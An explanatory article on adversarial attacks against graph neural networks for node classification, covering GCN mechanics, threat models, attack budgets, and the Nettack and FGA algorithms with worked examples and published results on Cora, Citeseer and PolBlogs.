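# Adversarial attacks on graph neural networks by edge rewiring and node injection, and how to judge whether they are practical

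## How a graph neural network classifies a node

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data in the form of a network, such as accounts that follow one another, papers that cite one another or customers who send one another money. One of its most common uses is to label the members of the network, such as marking an account as genuine or fake. It computes each label from the member's own description and the descriptions of the members around it. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the network that makes the model assign a wrong label. The attacker can add or delete links between existing members, or create new members and link them to existing ones.

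In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) presented what they called the first study of such attacks on graphs whose nodes have attributes. False data is easy to plant in many places where these models might be used. Spammers add false information to social networks, and fraudsters manipulate online reviews. It was less clear beforehand whether planted data would fool the model. Basing a label on many nodes could make it harder to change, but it could also make it easier, since one manipulated node affects the labels of nearby nodes. The outcome depends on how the model combines the nodes' data.

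### A citation network as a graph

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. In Cora, a standard benchmark, each node is a scientific paper and each edge is a citation between two papers. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) used a version with 2,708 papers and 5,429 edges and ignored the direction of the citations.

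The adjacency matrix A records the edges. It has one row and one column per paper, with a 1 where two papers share an edge and a 0 everywhere else. The sum of a node's row is its degree, the number of its neighbours. The average degree in Cora is about four, so nearly the whole matrix is zeros. If a paper has four neighbours, an attacker could delete any of its four edges or add any of 2,703 new ones.

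A second matrix, X, holds the node features. Each paper has a row of 1,433 numbers, which record the words that occur in it.

Every paper also belongs to one of seven subfields, which is its class. In semi-supervised node classification, the model is given the classes of a few nodes and has to predict the rest. Kipf and Welling gave their model 20 labelled papers per class, 140 in all, or about 5% of the papers. During training, the model could also use the features and edges of all 2,708 papers.

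Cora is small by current standards. In the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, Bahi (2026) notes that researchers now consider the citation networks too small to tell one model from another. Zügner and colleagues tested their attack on networks of about this size, which matters when interpreting their success rates.

### The graph convolutional network

Almost all graph neural networks work by message passing. Each node starts with a feature vector. In each round, or layer, every node receives a message from each of its neighbours. The model combines these messages with an operation that ignores their order (a sum, a mean or a maximum) and uses the result to update the node's vector. Architectures differ in how they form, combine and use the messages.

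The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is the most widely used of them, and it was the main victim model, meaning the model under attack, for Zügner and colleagues. With two layers it reads:

Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â · X · W₀ ) · W₁ )

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out, starting with X · W₀. W₀ is a table of weights that training adjusts. In Kipf and Welling's set-up, multiplying by W₀ turns each paper's 1,433 word features into 16 numbers. These numbers depend only on the paper's own features, because this step doesn't use the edges.

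The edges enter through Â, the normalised adjacency matrix. Two steps lead to it from A. One adds an edge from every node to itself, so that a node's own features count alongside those of its neighbours. The other scales each entry by the degrees of the two nodes it connects. Writing dᵢ for the degree of node i, the entry for two neighbours i and j is:

Âᵢⱼ = 1 / √( (dᵢ + 1)(dⱼ + 1) )

The same expression with i = j gives the weight of a node's own features, and all other entries are zero. The "+ 1" counts the added self-edge. Without the scaling, a node with hundreds of neighbours would have far larger values than a node with two, and stacking layers could make training numerically unstable. As a side effect, well-connected neighbours count for less, which matters for attacks. For a paper with three neighbours, a neighbour that also has three has a weight of 1/4, while one that has 99 has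 a weight of 1/20.

Multiplying by Â thus replaces each paper's 16 numbers with a weighted sum of its own numbers and its neighbours'. ReLU then sets negative values to zero. In the second layer, W₁ turns the 16 numbers into seven scores, one per class, and multiplying by Â combines each paper's scores with its neighbours' in the same way. Softmax converts the seven scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability.

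Training adjusts W₀ and W₁, about 23,000 numbers in total, to raise the probability of the correct class on the 140 labelled papers. The loss contains no term for the other papers, but their features and edges still affect the weights because Â mixes them into the labelled papers' vectors.

The formula also determines how far away a change can be and still affect a node's prediction. The outer Â combines vectors from the node's neighbours, and the inner Â has already mixed each of those vectors with the features of the neighbours' own neighbours. A prediction therefore depends on features up to two edges away, the two-hop neighbourhood, and a model with more layers uses features from further away. If every paper had four neighbours, up to 16 other papers would feed into each prediction. An attacker could use any of them to influence the target node, the node whose label the attacker wants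 to change, without modifying the target itself. Edges can also have a slight effect beyond two hops. The weight of a node two steps away depends on its degree, so connecting it to a node further out changes the result a little, even though the features of that further node don't reach the target.

### Why neighbours help, and when they mislead

On Cora, the GCN labelled 81.5% of test papers correctly, compared with 55.1% for a comparable network that didn't use the edges. The gap was almost as wide on Citeseer, another citation network (70.3% against 46.5%), and much narrower on Pubmed (79.0% against 71.4%). These gaps measure how much unaltered edges improve accuracy. Altering edges can lower accuracy by more than the gap, because a model that relies on misleading edges can do worse than one that uses no edges.

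Edges help here because of homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to share a label or have similar features. Papers mostly cite papers in their own subfield, so averaging over neighbours cancels some of the noise in any single paper's words. The simplest measure is edge homophily, the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. It can mislead when classes differ in size, as *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (2022) points out. Suppose 90% of edge ends belong to genuine accounts and 10% to fake ones. Edges placed at random would then join two accounts of the same class 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so an edge homophily of 0.82 would be no higher than chance. Adjusted homophily corrects for this by subtracting the chance level from the edge homophily and dividing the result by one minus the chance level, so that random edges score zero.

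Homophily can also vary a good deal from node to node, which a single figure for the whole graph doesn't show. *AGS-GNN* (2024) computed the share of same-class neighbours for each node. It found that both homophilic and heterophilic graphs (heterophily is the opposite of homophily) contain some nodes whose neighbours are mostly similar to them and others whose neighbours are mostly dissimilar. For an attack on one chosen node, that node's neighbourhood matters more than the graph's average.

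A graph neural network can still classify nodes well when the graph is heterophilic. If nodes of class A link only to nodes of class B, and vice versa, a neighbour's class determines the node's own. *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (2024) therefore treats both strongly homophilic and strongly heterophilic datasets as easy for these models. *ASEHybrid* (2026) prefers a measure called label informativeness, which is 0 when a neighbour's label carries no information about the node's label and 1 when it fully determines it. The paper reports that this measure tracks performance much better than homophily alone. Classification is harder when links are uninformative or deceptive. Bahi gives the example of fraudulent accounts that link to legitimate ones for cover, so that averaging over neighbours erases the signal. This is a crude edge attack that people can carry out without an algorithm.

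### The margin, and when the model meets the graph

The classification margin measures how close a node is to being misclassified. It is the model's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. If a paper's true class has probability 0.55 and the runner-up has 0.30, the margin is 0.25. A node with a negative margin is misclassified. The GCN misclassifies nearly one in five Cora papers without any attack, so a negative margin counts as a success for the attacker only if the margin was positive on the clean graph.

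It also matters whether the model has already processed the target during training. In the transductive setting it has, because the training graph includes the nodes to be labelled, with their features and edges but without their labels. Kipf and Welling's experiments on Cora are transductive. An attacker who alters such a graph before training (a poisoning attack) changes both the learned weights and the target's surroundings.

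In the inductive setting, the model must label nodes or whole graphs that were not in the training data. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, argued that production systems need this because they constantly encounter new posts, users and videos. The GCN formula can be used in this setting too, since the sizes of W₀ and W₁ don't depend on the number of nodes. But *Machine Learning on Graphs* (2020) cautions that the weights may depend strongly on the particular graph used in training. An attack that changes the graph after training, leaving the weights unchanged, is called an evasion attack.

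### A worked example with averages

An invented one-layer model shows the basic arithmetic of an attack. It has two classes, A and B. Every node has a fixed score, equal to its score for A minus its score for B. The model averages the scores of a node and its neighbours, and predicts A if the mean is positive. For a node that truly belongs to A, the mean is its classification margin. Hamilton and colleagues use the same plain mean in one version of their model, and note that it differs from the GCN's rule only by a minor normalisation constant.

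For example, suppose a target node of class A scores 0.2 and has two neighbours, which score 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 1.2 / 3 = 0.4, and the model correctly predicts A. If an attacker adds one edge from the target to a node that scores −1.6, the mean becomes (1.2 − 1.6) / 4 = −0.1 and the predicted label changes to B, even though the target's own score is still 0.2.

Another target also scores 0.2 but has 20 neighbours with an average score of 0.5. One such edge hardly changes the mean. Six lower it to 0.02, and a seventh makes it negative, which flips the label.

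| | Target with 2 neighbours | Target with 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Own score | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum of neighbours' scores | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Mean before the attack | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| New edges needed (to nodes scoring −1.6) | 1 | 7 |
| Mean after the attack | −0.10 | −0.04 |

The attacker has to outweigh the total of the scores, which is the mean times (degree + 1). At an equal margin, the number of edges needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to degree. The well-connected target's slightly higher starting mean explains little of the difference, since attacking it would still take six edges if the mean were exactly 0.4. Zügner and colleagues found high-degree nodes slightly harder to attack in practice. Relative to existing edges, though, the well-connected target is no safer. Seven new edges on top of 20 is a smaller proportional change than one on top of two, so an attacker whose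 budget (the number of changes allowed) rises with the target's degree loses little by targeting well-connected nodes.

The choice of new neighbour also matters. If the attacker had picked nodes that score −0.4, the attack on the target with two neighbours would have needed four edges instead of one. Much of an attack algorithm's work is finding the few most damaging edges among thousands of candidates.

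The example leaves out most of the difficulty of planning a real attack. Its scores are fixed, whereas a GCN computes them with learned weights. An attacker may not know those weights, and they change if the owner retrains the model on the altered graph.

It also ignores degree normalisation. Suppose the model uses GCN weights, and each neighbour of the target with two neighbours has three edges. After the attacker adds an edge, the target and its two old neighbours contribute 0.30 in total. A new neighbour with three edges contributes −0.40 and flips the label. A new neighbour with 99 edges contributes only −0.08, so the attack fails.

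Most model owners would not give up the second layer, because it makes the model more accurate. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports an accuracy of 79.8% for a two-layer GCN and 70.8% for a one-layer GCN. With two rounds of averaging, the attacker's chosen node is averaged with its own neighbours before its value reaches the target in the second round. If the node that scores −1.6 has three neighbours at 0.5 each, its average after the first round, with the target now included, is 0.02, and most of its effect is gone. The second layer also gives the attacker more places to change edges, because an edge attached to one of the target's neighbours now affects the target too.

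## Stating what the attacker can see, change and spend

An attack's success rate means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. An attack that flips a label by adding one edge, without access to the model, is much more worrying than one that needs twenty edges and full access to the weights. Published attacks differ in the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes.

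### One label or many

An attacker often cares about a single node, as when a fraudster wants one account to pass as genuine and doesn't mind how the model labels the others. A saboteur might instead want as many errors as possible. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, presented what they called the first poisoning attack with this wider aim and measured its success by the misclassification rate over all unlabelled nodes.

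Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, call an attack on a small set of nodes "targeted" and an attack on overall accuracy "untargeted". Papers use these terms inconsistently. Lan and Yuan (2026), in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, call their attack untargeted because any wrong class counts as a success, even though it attacks one node at a time.

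*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) focuses on attacks against chosen nodes because they are often harder to detect in real systems. That seems right, since an owner who tracks overall accuracy might notice a drop of several points, but not one wrong label among thousands.

An attacker may not need the model to predict the wrong label. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that distort the model's confidence without changing the predicted class. In its example, a fraudster lowers an account's fraud score from 99% to 60%, which makes an automated system less likely to act on it. The misclassification rate would not change, so how to measure the damage depends on the attacker's goal.

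### Before or after training

A poisoning attacker, who changes the graph before training, has to solve:

minimise L_atk( f_θ*(G′) ) over all permitted graphs G′

where θ* is the θ that minimises L_train( f_θ(G′) )

Here G′ is the altered graph, f_θ is the model with weights θ, and L_atk is a loss that is low when the model errs in the way the attacker wants. The second line is the owner's training run on the altered graph. This makes the problem a two-level (or bilevel) optimisation, because the attacker's best choice depends on the weights that training produces, and those weights change with every choice. In evasion, training is already over, so the original graph G replaces G′ in the second line, as in Jin and colleagues' version of the formula, and the weights are the same for every candidate graph.

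The difference in computation is large. Cora's 2,708 papers form about 3.7 million pairs, and each pair is an edge the attacker could add or delete. Under poisoning, testing each change separately would take 3.7 million training runs, and testing every combination of two changes would take nearly seven trillion. Attackers therefore need shortcuts. Zügner and colleagues chose all their changes using a stand-in model with fixed weights, then trained the victim model on the altered graph to see whether the label had changed.

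They still thought poisoning was the better match for transductive learning, where an altered target is already part of the training data. They considered it unrealistic to assume that the weights stay as they were on the clean graph.

Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) took the opposite view in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, arguing that in the most common real case the owner has already trained the model and deployed it in secret. Their benchmark therefore uses evasion in an inductive setting and assumes that the owner can trust the training data. They also pointed out that an earlier competition on injected nodes was flawed because its transductive set-up let defenders memorise the genuine nodes and pick out the new ones.

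Both arguments depend on how the owner runs the system. A platform that retrains every night on the live graph is open to poisoning, while one that trains once a quarter and scores new accounts every hour faces mostly evasion.

For attacks on single nodes, whether the model is retrained after the attack may matter less than the dispute suggests. Ngo and colleagues allowed one change per target and attacked a GCN with and without retraining. Nettack (the algorithm of Zügner and colleagues) flipped 29.6% of targets on Cora without retraining and 33.5% with it. On Citeseer it flipped 28.1% and 36.4%. PR-BCD, an attack built for large graphs, flipped almost the same share of Citeseer targets either way, 34.5% without retraining and 34.3% with it. Retraining therefore did not repair the damage. Some of the increase for Nettack may come from retraining itself, because the targets included nodes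 with very small margins, whose predicted labels can change from one training run to the next.

Timing mattered far more in Zügner and Günnemann's attack on overall accuracy, which altered 25% of the edges of Cora-ML, a related citation network. A model trained on the clean graph had 85% accuracy when run on the original edges and 83% when run on the altered ones. A model trained on the altered graph had only about 50% accuracy, even when run on the original edges. The attack was designed to spoil training, so this result doesn't show that evasion is weak in general.

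### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker sees everything, including the model's weights. Few real attackers have this access, and researchers usually assume it to find the worst case.

In the most common usage, a grey-box attacker can see the graph, the features and the training labels, but not the model. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) argues that this assumption is reasonable for citation networks, because links, texts and topics are public while the model is proprietary. The argument is weaker for a bank, which keeps its transaction graph about as secret as its model.

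With the data in hand, the attacker can train a surrogate model, plan the attack on it, and hope that the same changes also fool the victim. Researchers call this transfer. The surrogate of Zügner and colleagues is the two-layer GCN without its ReLU step:

Z = softmax( Â² · X · W )

Without ReLU between them, the two weight tables W₀ and W₁ combine into one table W. An edge then affects the target's scores only through Â², which the attacker can update with little computation for each candidate edge. The surrogate doesn't have to match the victim exactly, but it can mislead the attacker. Lan and Yuan avoid using one because its decision boundary may differ from the victim's.

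The attacker may not need to see the whole graph. When Zügner and colleagues let the attacker see only the 10% of the graph nearest the target node, changes to the target's own edges and features still did considerable damage.

A black-box attacker cannot look inside the model and may have to rely on queries, submitting a graph and reading the answer. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) ranked types of access by how much they reveal. White-box access reveals the most, followed by queries that return confidence scores, then queries that return only labels. In the least informative case, the attacker can query some samples but must attack others.

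An attacker who sees only labels gets much less information than one who sees scores. Suppose a new edge lowers the target's margin from 0.25 to 0.20. With scores, the attacker can see that the edge helped and build on it, but with only labels, the attacker learns nothing until the label flips.

Papers define these categories differently. Jin and colleagues' black-box attacker has no training labels, while Zheng and colleagues' has the labels, the graph and a limited number of queries, so Jin's group lists Nettack as grey-box and Zheng's lists it as black-box. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses "strict black-box" for an attacker who plans the whole attack on a surrogate. In *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025), a "gray-box" attacker has no training data but may query the victim. The "gray-box"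 attacker in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) knows little more than that the target uses a graph neural network, which is less than most black-box attackers know.

Listing what the attacker can see, change and spend is safer than just labelling the attack white-box, grey-box or black-box. Secrecy is also a poor defence. Zheng and colleagues invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if an opponent learns how it works, and expect a good defence to remain partly effective once attackers know something about it.

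### Acting on the target or through its neighbours

Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target from the attacker nodes, which are the nodes the attacker can manipulate. The attacker can change a feature only if it belongs to an attacker node, and an edge only if at least one end is an attacker node. An attack is direct if the target is the only attacker node, and an influencer attack if the target is not an attacker node.

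A fraudster disguising their own account can attack directly. Someone who has hijacked a few accounts and wants the model to mislabel a stranger's account has to use the hijacked ones as influencers. An influencer could cut its own edge to the target and still satisfy the edge rule, so a threat model should specify whether that is permitted.

An influencer attack on edges needs a model with at least two layers. In an invented example, the earlier target has a score of 0.2 and two neighbours, and the model averages twice instead of once. Each neighbour has three edges and a value of 0.5 after the first round. Without an attack, the target's final mean is 0.47. A direct edge to a node that scores −1.6 and has three other neighbours at 0.5 lowers that mean to 0.23. Attaching the same node to one of the target's neighbours instead lowers the neighbour's value to 0.08 and the target's mean to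 0.33. The influencer edge therefore does about 60% as much damage as the direct edge.

Zügner and colleagues compared direct and influencer attacks by training a GCN on altered versions of Cora-ML. The GCN correctly labelled 90% of the targets when trained on the clean graph, 1% after direct attacks and 67% after influencer attacks through five randomly chosen neighbours. For influencer attacks, the attacker also had to know about 75% of the graph, compared with 10% for direct attacks.

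### Counting the changes

The simplest budget is a total. Zügner and colleagues add up feature changes and edge changes:

Σ |Xᵤᵢ − X′ᵤᵢ| + Σ |Aᵤᵥ − A′ᵤᵥ| ≤ Δ

The first sum runs over every node u and feature i, and the second runs over every pair of nodes once. Adding a word to a paper therefore counts the same as adding a citation, and moving an edge from one neighbour to another counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition.

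For attacks on overall accuracy, the budget Δ is usually a share of all edges, Δ = γ · |E|, where |E| is the number of edges and γ is often 5%. Zügner and Günnemann report results at 1%, 5% and 10%. Robustness studies commonly use only the largest connected part of Cora, which has 2,485 papers and 5,069 edges, so 5% allows about 253 changes. The full version has 5,429 edges and would allow 271. On OGB-arXiv, a citation network with about 169,000 papers and 1,166,243 edges, 5% is about 58,300 changes.

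The same percentage also allows more changes per node on the larger graph, because papers in OGB-arXiv have more citations than papers in Cora. Each changed edge has two endpoints, which gives one endpoint for every five papers on Cora and about two for every three on OGB-arXiv.

A share of all edges doesn't stop the attacker from spending all 253 changes on one paper. A per-node cap does:

Σᵥ |Aᵤᵥ − A′ᵤᵥ| ≤ Δᵤ for every node u

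Dai and colleagues limit the number of changes and only allow a new edge to join nodes that are already within b steps of each other. They justify both limits with friendship networks, where adding or dropping many friends in a short time looks suspicious, as does befriending someone with whom one has no friend in common.

The cap can also depend on the node. Zügner and colleagues set it at the target's degree plus two because high-degree nodes are harder to attack. Even then, the victim model correctly classified 5% of targets with 100 or more neighbours, compared with 0.3% of targets with one to five.

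The table shows how much the choice of budget matters for the two targets in the averaging example by comparing a fixed budget of five new edges with a budget of the target's degree plus two.

| Target | Score of each new neighbour | New edges needed | Fixed budget of 5 | Degree plus two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 neighbours | −1.6 | 1 | Label flips | Label flips (budget 4) |
| 20 neighbours | −1.6 | 7 | Label holds | Label flips (budget 22) |
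| 2 neighbours | −0.4 | 4 | Label flips | Label flips (budget 4) |
| 20 neighbours | −0.4 | 26 | Label holds | Label holds (budget 22) |

A fixed limit on edge changes shows which nodes an attacker with given resources can reach. If a fraudster can get five strangers to accept a friend request, the well-connected target is safe in both cases. A degree-based limit tests whether the model fails when the number of changes allowed grows with the target's number of neighbours. This is useful for comparing algorithms, since well-connected targets would otherwise survive because they have more neighbours. But a success rate near 100% under a limit of degree plus two doesn't mean that well-connected accounts are easy to attack.

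The degree-plus-two rule is also very permissive. If it limits only the number of edge changes, the attacker can delete every edge the target has and add two new ones. Separate tests are needed to judge whether anyone would notice and whether the target's old label would still be right.

Node injection needs budgets of its own. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, write them as:

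|V_atk| ≤ Δ, 1 ≤ dᵤ ≤ b, min(X) ≤ Xᵤ ≤ max(X)

Node injection budgets limit the number of injected nodes, the number of edges per injected node, and the range of their feature values. An example configuration from Zheng and colleagues for their version of Cora allows 20 new nodes with up to 20 edges each and features between −0.9 and 0.9. That permits up to 400 new edges, well above the 253 edge changes in a 5% budget. *TDGIA* (2021) sets the number of injected nodes at 1% of the number of target nodes. Lan and Yuan inject only one node with one edge per target.

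The feature range is the weakest of these limits. If features record which words occur in a paper, the range allows any value between 0 and 1 for each word, and even a fake paper that contains the entire vocabulary. Lan and Yuan also cap how many features may be active.

### A threat model for a fake-account classifier

The following invented threat model concerns a social platform that uses a graph neural network to label accounts as genuine or fake. It borrows one idea from *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, where the attacker cannot edit the graph's features directly and must act through real traffic without breaking the underlying attack.

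| Choice | Invented setting |
|---|---|
| Goal | Change the label of one fake account from "fake" to "genuine". The account must still be able to send its spam. |
| Timing | Evasion. The platform trains the model on the first of each month and scores accounts daily. |
| Knowledge | Public profiles and friend lists within two steps of the target. No weights, architecture or training labels. |
| Feedback | Labels only, through whether the platform restricts an account. At most ten observations. |
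| Permitted changes | Send friend requests from the target, create new accounts, and edit the profiles of accounts the attacker owns. |
| Ruled out | Changing edges between other people's accounts, or setting features that the platform computes, such as account age. |
| Budget at the target | At most five new friendships with existing users. |
| Budget for new accounts | At most three, each with up to ten friendships (including any with the target) and profile values within the range of existing accounts. |
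| Success | The label changes and stays changed for seven daily scorings. Only targets labelled "fake" beforehand count. |

This attacker can't train a surrogate model on the platform's labels, but could train a rough one by noting which nearby accounts the platform has restricted. The timing row also has a weakness, because under the seven-day condition an attack launched on the 28th has to survive retraining on the altered graph. The owner would therefore need to test it as a poisoning attack too.

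## Changing edges around one chosen node

An attacker who may change only a few edges near one target node must choose which ones. Nettack, a 2018 algorithm by Zügner and colleagues, scores every permitted change on a surrogate model, makes the most damaging one, and repeats the process on the altered graph. Three later attacks, FGA, SGA and GOttack, keep this loop but differ in how they compute the scores or which changes they score.

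### Nettack's search

The surrogate is a GCN without its ReLU step, so a node's class scores are its row of Â²XW. For a target t whose current class is c_old, Nettack tries to maximise this loss:

L = max over c ≠ c_old of [Â²XW]ₜ,c − [Â²XW]ₜ,c_old

L is the classification margin with its sign reversed, computed from raw scores instead of probabilities. The formula can omit softmax because the logarithm of softmax subtracts the same amount from every class's score, and that amount cancels in the difference. The surrogate misclassifies the target when L is above zero.

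The attack then runs as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on the unaltered graph and keep W fixed from then on.
2. List the edge and feature changes open to the attacker nodes. Each must also pass a test meant to keep it unnoticed, based on the degree distribution for edges and on word co-occurrence for features.
3. For each listed edge, compute the value of L after flipping it (adding it if it is absent, deleting it if it is present). Do the same for each feature.
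4. Make the one change that gives the highest L.
5. Return to step 2 with the altered graph, until no budget remains.

The averaging example shows how the choices develop. The target scores 0.2, its neighbours score 0.6 and 0.4, and the mean is 0.4. In the first round, adding an edge to a node that scores −1.6 lowers the mean to −0.1. Deleting the 0.6 neighbour lowers it only to 0.3, and deleting the 0.4 neighbour leaves it at 0.4, because that neighbour's score equals the mean. The greedy choice is to add the edge, which flips the label. Suppose the attacker goes on to spend the whole degree-plus-two budget of four changes, and that more nodes scoring −1.6 are available:

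| Round | Mean after adding a −1.6 node | Mean after deleting the 0.6 neighbour | Mean after deleting the 0.4 neighbour | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Add |
| 2 | −0.40 | −0.33 | −0.27 | Add |
| 3 | −0.60 | −0.65 | −0.60 | Delete 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.84 | (already gone) | −1.00 | Delete 0.4 |

In the later rounds, deleting an edge works better than adding one because the old neighbours now lie far above the mean, and each deletion also leaves fewer nodes to average over. The target ends up with none of its original neighbours and two from the other class.

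A greedy search, which makes the best single change at each step, isn't guaranteed to find the best set of four changes, although no other set does better here. Zügner and colleagues used it because finding the best set exactly is intractable.

### Rescoring an edge cheaply

Step 3 takes most of the computation. In the 2,485-paper version of Cora, a direct attack has to score 2,484 possible edges in every round, and recomputing Â² from scratch for each one would be slow.

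Nettack avoids this in two ways. It computes XW only once, since flipping an edge changes neither the features nor the surrogate's weights. It also needs only the target's row of Â². The entry for a node u in that row adds up the two-step routes from the target to u, and a route through a middle node k has this weight:

1 / ( (dₖ + 1) · √( (dₜ + 1)(dᵤ + 1) ) )

A direct neighbour also has two-step routes to the target, because every node has an edge to itself. Flipping the edge between nodes m and n creates or removes only routes that use that edge, and changes only the degrees of m and n. Nettack can therefore take the old entry, subtract the few terms that involve m or n, add their new values and rescale. The number of terms doesn't depend on the size of the graph, so each update takes constant time.

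Suppose the target has two neighbours, u has three, and the node between them also has three. The route's weight is 1 / (4 · √12), or 0.072. If the attacker adds one edge to the middle node, the weight falls to 1 / (5 · √12), or 0.058. The attacker only has to recompute the middle node's factor for this route.

Constant time applies to one entry of the row. To rescore an edge, Nettack has to update an entry for each node within two steps of the target. The cost of the whole attack is:

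O( Δ · a · (N · h + D) )

Here Δ is the budget, a the number of attacker nodes, N the number of nodes in the graph, h the size of the target's two-hop neighbourhood and D the number of features. If the target's two-hop neighbourhood contains 20 papers, one round of a direct attack on Cora takes about 50,000 entry updates. An influencer attack through five neighbours takes about five times as many.

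Feature changes are simpler than edge changes because, with the edges and the competing class c fixed, L is linear in X, so each feature contributes independently. Adding word i to node u changes L by exactly [Â²]ₜᵤ · (Wᵢ,c − Wᵢ,c_old). In the surrogate, edge changes did more damage than feature changes. Combining the two did the most damage, and about three changes were enough to cause a misclassification.

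### What the 2018 experiment found

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs joined by 16,714 links. They repeated the test over five random splits of each dataset. In each split, 20% of the nodes had labels, half for training the surrogate and half for deciding when to stop training. They picked 40 targets that the surrogate classified correctly: the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest, and 20 at random. The attack budget was the target's degree plus two. They retrained the victim model after the attack.

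The table gives the share of targets that a GCN still classified correctly.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Fast gradient sign method, direct | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Random edges, direct | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack, through five neighbours | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The "random" attack adds edges only to nodes of a different class from the target, so the attacker has to know or guess the classes. On Cora-ML, adding random edges this way lowered the GCN's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.61, and choosing the edges well lowered it further to 0.01.

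The changes also lowered the accuracy of models that differ more from the surrogate. On Cora-ML, the share of correct labels fell from 0.84 to 0.17 for Column Networks, another neural network for graphs, and from 0.82 to 0.02 for DeepWalk, which learns from random walks and does not use node features.

Because the budget grew with degree, success varied little between targets. After the attack, the model still correctly classified 0.3% of the least connected targets, 0.9% of those with six to ten neighbours, 1.4% of those with 11 to 20, 3.6% of those with 21 to 100, and 5% of the best connected. Before the attack, it had correctly classified every target with more than ten neighbours.

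To test an attacker who sees only part of the graph, the researchers built subgraphs outward from the target. Nettack trained its surrogate and chose its changes using only the subgraph. The researchers then copied the changes into the full graph and trained a GCN on it. In this test, 10% of the graph was enough for a direct attack, while an influencer attack needed about 75%. A direct attack still needed the fewest changes when Nettack had access to the whole graph.

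These results are now mainly of historical interest because the attacker was allowed so many changes. When limited to a single change, Nettack flipped the predicted class of only about a third of Cora targets in 2026 tests by Ngo and colleagues. They also object that choosing targets by margin may leave too few well-connected nodes in the sample.

### Following the gradient

Nettack tries each candidate edge and records the result. A gradient attack instead estimates the effect of every edge at once. It treats each entry of the adjacency matrix as a continuous variable and computes how steeply the loss rises or falls as that entry changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in the table above is adapted from an attack on image classifiers, where the inputs really are continuous.

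Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, built a version for graphs, usually called FGA. It trains an ordinary GCN, with its ReLU step, and uses the loss −ln Zₜ,c, where c is the target's true class. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every pair of nodes:

gᵢⱼ = ∂L / ∂Aᵢⱼ

Edges have no direction, so FGA averages the gradients gᵢⱼ and gⱼᵢ. A positive average means that adding the edge should raise the loss, and a negative one means that deleting it should. FGA ignores positive values for pairs that already have an edge and negative values for pairs that don't, since those changes are impossible. It then adds or deletes the edge for the remaining pair with the largest absolute value, recomputes the gradients on the altered graph, and repeats until it has made the allowed number of changes.

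The weakness of this approach is that a gradient describes a very small change, while an edge goes from 0 to 1 in a single jump. In the averaging example the error is easy to calculate. Let n be the number of nodes in the average, including the target. For a node with score s, the estimated and true changes in the mean are:

| Change | Gradient's estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|
| Add the node | (s − mean) / n | (s − mean) / (n + 1) |
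| Delete the node | −(s − mean) / n | −(s − mean) / (n − 1) |

The gradient overestimates the effect of additions and underestimates the effect of deletions. For the first two rounds, the gradient attack and exact scoring still add the same edges. In round three the mean is −0.4 and n is 5. The gradient predicts a mean of −0.64 after adding another −1.6 node and −0.60 after deleting the 0.6 neighbour, so the gradient attack adds the node. The true values are −0.60 and −0.65, so deletion lowers the mean more. By the end of round four, the gradient attack has lowered the mean to −0.84, while exact scoring has lowered it to −1.00.

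The gradient had the right sign in this case, but when Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against true changes in the loss, they found cases where the signs disagreed. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) similarly object to gradient attacks in general, saying that treating edges as continuous leads to solutions far from the best available.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. FGSM came close to Nettack on Cora-ML, but on PolBlogs it left 41% of targets correctly classified, more than random edges did. Chen and colleagues found the opposite ranking in their tests, which allowed up to 20 changed links per target. On Cora, FGA restricted to the target's own links fooled the GCN on every target, with an average of 3.2 links. Nettack succeeded on 92.9% of targets and needed an average of 6.1 links, counting each failure as 20. On PolBlogs, FGA succeeded on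 85.7% of targets and Nettack on 83.0%.

FGA and Nettack differed in more than their use of gradients or exact scores. FGA chose its changes using the GCN itself, while Nettack used its linear surrogate and could choose only edges that passed its degree test. The targets and budgets also differed from those used in the 2018 experiments, and each group found its own method to be the best.

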